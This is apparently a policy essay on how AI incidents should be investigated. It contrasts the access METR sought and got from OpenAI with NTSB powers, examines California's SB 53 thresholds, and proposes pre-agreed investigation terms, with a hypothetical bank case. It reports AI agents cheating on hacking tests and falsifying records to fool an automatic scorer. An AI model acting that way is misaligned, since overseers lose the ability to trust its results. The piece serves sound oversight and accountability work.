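Shortly before METR agreed terms with OpenAI, it described the access that such investigations need. The Decoder summarises the proposal in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

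| What METR asked for | What it got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
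| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The biggest limitation was that METR could not use the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The precaution was reasonable, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the agents with only solvable tasks to see whether they still cheated. They therefore based their answer to the seventh question on transcripts, which are better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it.

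Air-accident investigators have much stronger powers. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, decides which questions to pursue. The airline must preserve the wreckage and records, and the board can subpoena evidence. The manufacturer's engineers usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but they work under the board's direction and cannot veto its report. Some evidence still stays secret. For example, Congress, rather than the airline, barred the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, so the board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts instead.

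NTSB investigations often take more than a year, whereas METR and Redwood published within a month of starting. A sensible system would include both a quick first report at the company's invitation and a slower investigation that the company cannot refuse.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

An incident-reporting threshold is the point at which a company must tell an authority that something has gone wrong. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mission Local reports that an official from that office told lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". An analysis by the California Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

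- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The first and third do not apply because no deaths or injuries were reported. The second does not apply because the Act limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

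It is less clear whether the deception clause applied. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking. Better reasons to think the clause did not apply are that the agents seem to have falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff, and that the final text of the Act also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Still, a lawyer could argue either way, and the official spoke before the investigators had found the falsified records.

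A threshold based on harm depends partly on luck, because the same failure might injure nobody one month and many people the next. US aviation rules avoid this by listing events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight-control failure, that an airline must report immediately even if everyone lands safely. OpenAI has proposed something similar for AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also concludes that California must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. New York could adopt a list of events too, as could Illinois, which has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating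 the Frontier* (2026).

Officials would learn more from a lower threshold than the public would. According to CalMatters (2025), the state shares the reports with legislators and the governor, though trade secrets may be removed even from the versions they receive.

### Terms to agree before an incident

METR and Redwood had to negotiate access after the attack, when OpenAI had a great deal to lose and was not obliged to let them in. A company that agrees to terms in advance has less reason to resist, because it does not yet know which questions will embarrass it. The OpenAI case suggests seven such terms.

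| Term | What to agree | Reason from the OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A list of events that start an investigation, whether or not they hurt anyone | The attack fell below California's threshold |
| Preservation of records | No deletion after the first sign of trouble; a working copy of the model; fingerprints of the records lodged with an outsider | OpenAI erased the agents' earlier messages on 6 July |
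| Scope | Investigators choose the dates and may examine managers' decisions | They could not assess the decision to restart the tests |
| Access to records | Investigators write the search rule and check a random sample for gaps | The first transcripts covered about 30% of the activity |
| Access to models and staff | Supervised use of every model involved; interviews with managers as well as engineers | Nobody could run the main model |
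| Redactions and disputes | Fixed categories; a reason for each cut; a named outsider who settles disputes within days; a full copy for the regulator | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| Right to publish | A date, no veto, a redaction statement, and a right of reply for the company | Worries about future access influenced the editing |

The agreement should also include a budget. Few nonprofits could pay $400,000 for six days of computing, and investigators who depend on free credits need the company's goodwill to finish the investigation.

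Companies will probably resist the scope term most, because findings about managers could be used in a lawsuit. US law reduces this risk in aviation by barring NTSB reports as evidence in claims for damages. A contract cannot bind courts or injured outsiders in this way, so people may speak less frankly in an investigation set up by contract than in one backed by statute.

### A wrongly refused loan

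Suppose the bank finds that it refused application 7Q4M because of a car loan that the applicant had already paid off. It approves her application, but it still has to find out why the old debt counted against her and how many other people the same fault affected. The licence requires an investigation if the cause of a wrong refusal could affect other applicants, but not if it was a typing error in a single file.

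The bank and the vendor stop deleting records that day, and the vendor keeps version 2 and its data preparation software in working order. The regulator appoints an investigator, who starts with every refusal under version 2 but may look further back if the fault seems older. The investigator corrects the debts in applications and resubmits them to version 2, reads both companies' logs, and interviews the loan officer, the engineers who maintain the data feed and their managers. Among other things, the investigator asks all of them whether anyone had noticed the problem before the complaint.

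To check that the bank has handed over everything, the investigator picks 100 scores at random from the vendor's billing records and looks for each one in the bank's log. If all 100 are there, probably no more than about 3% of the records are missing from the log. The vendor may redact only what the withholding register already allows, and the regulator settles any dispute within ten working days. The investigator needs the weights only if version 2 still gives the wrong score when the debt figures are correct.

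If the cause turns out to be a data feed that the bank updated only once a quarter, the bank rescores everyone it refused because of out-of-date debt records and writes to those it should have approved. The regulator publishes a short report that starts with a redaction statement and gives the number of people affected.
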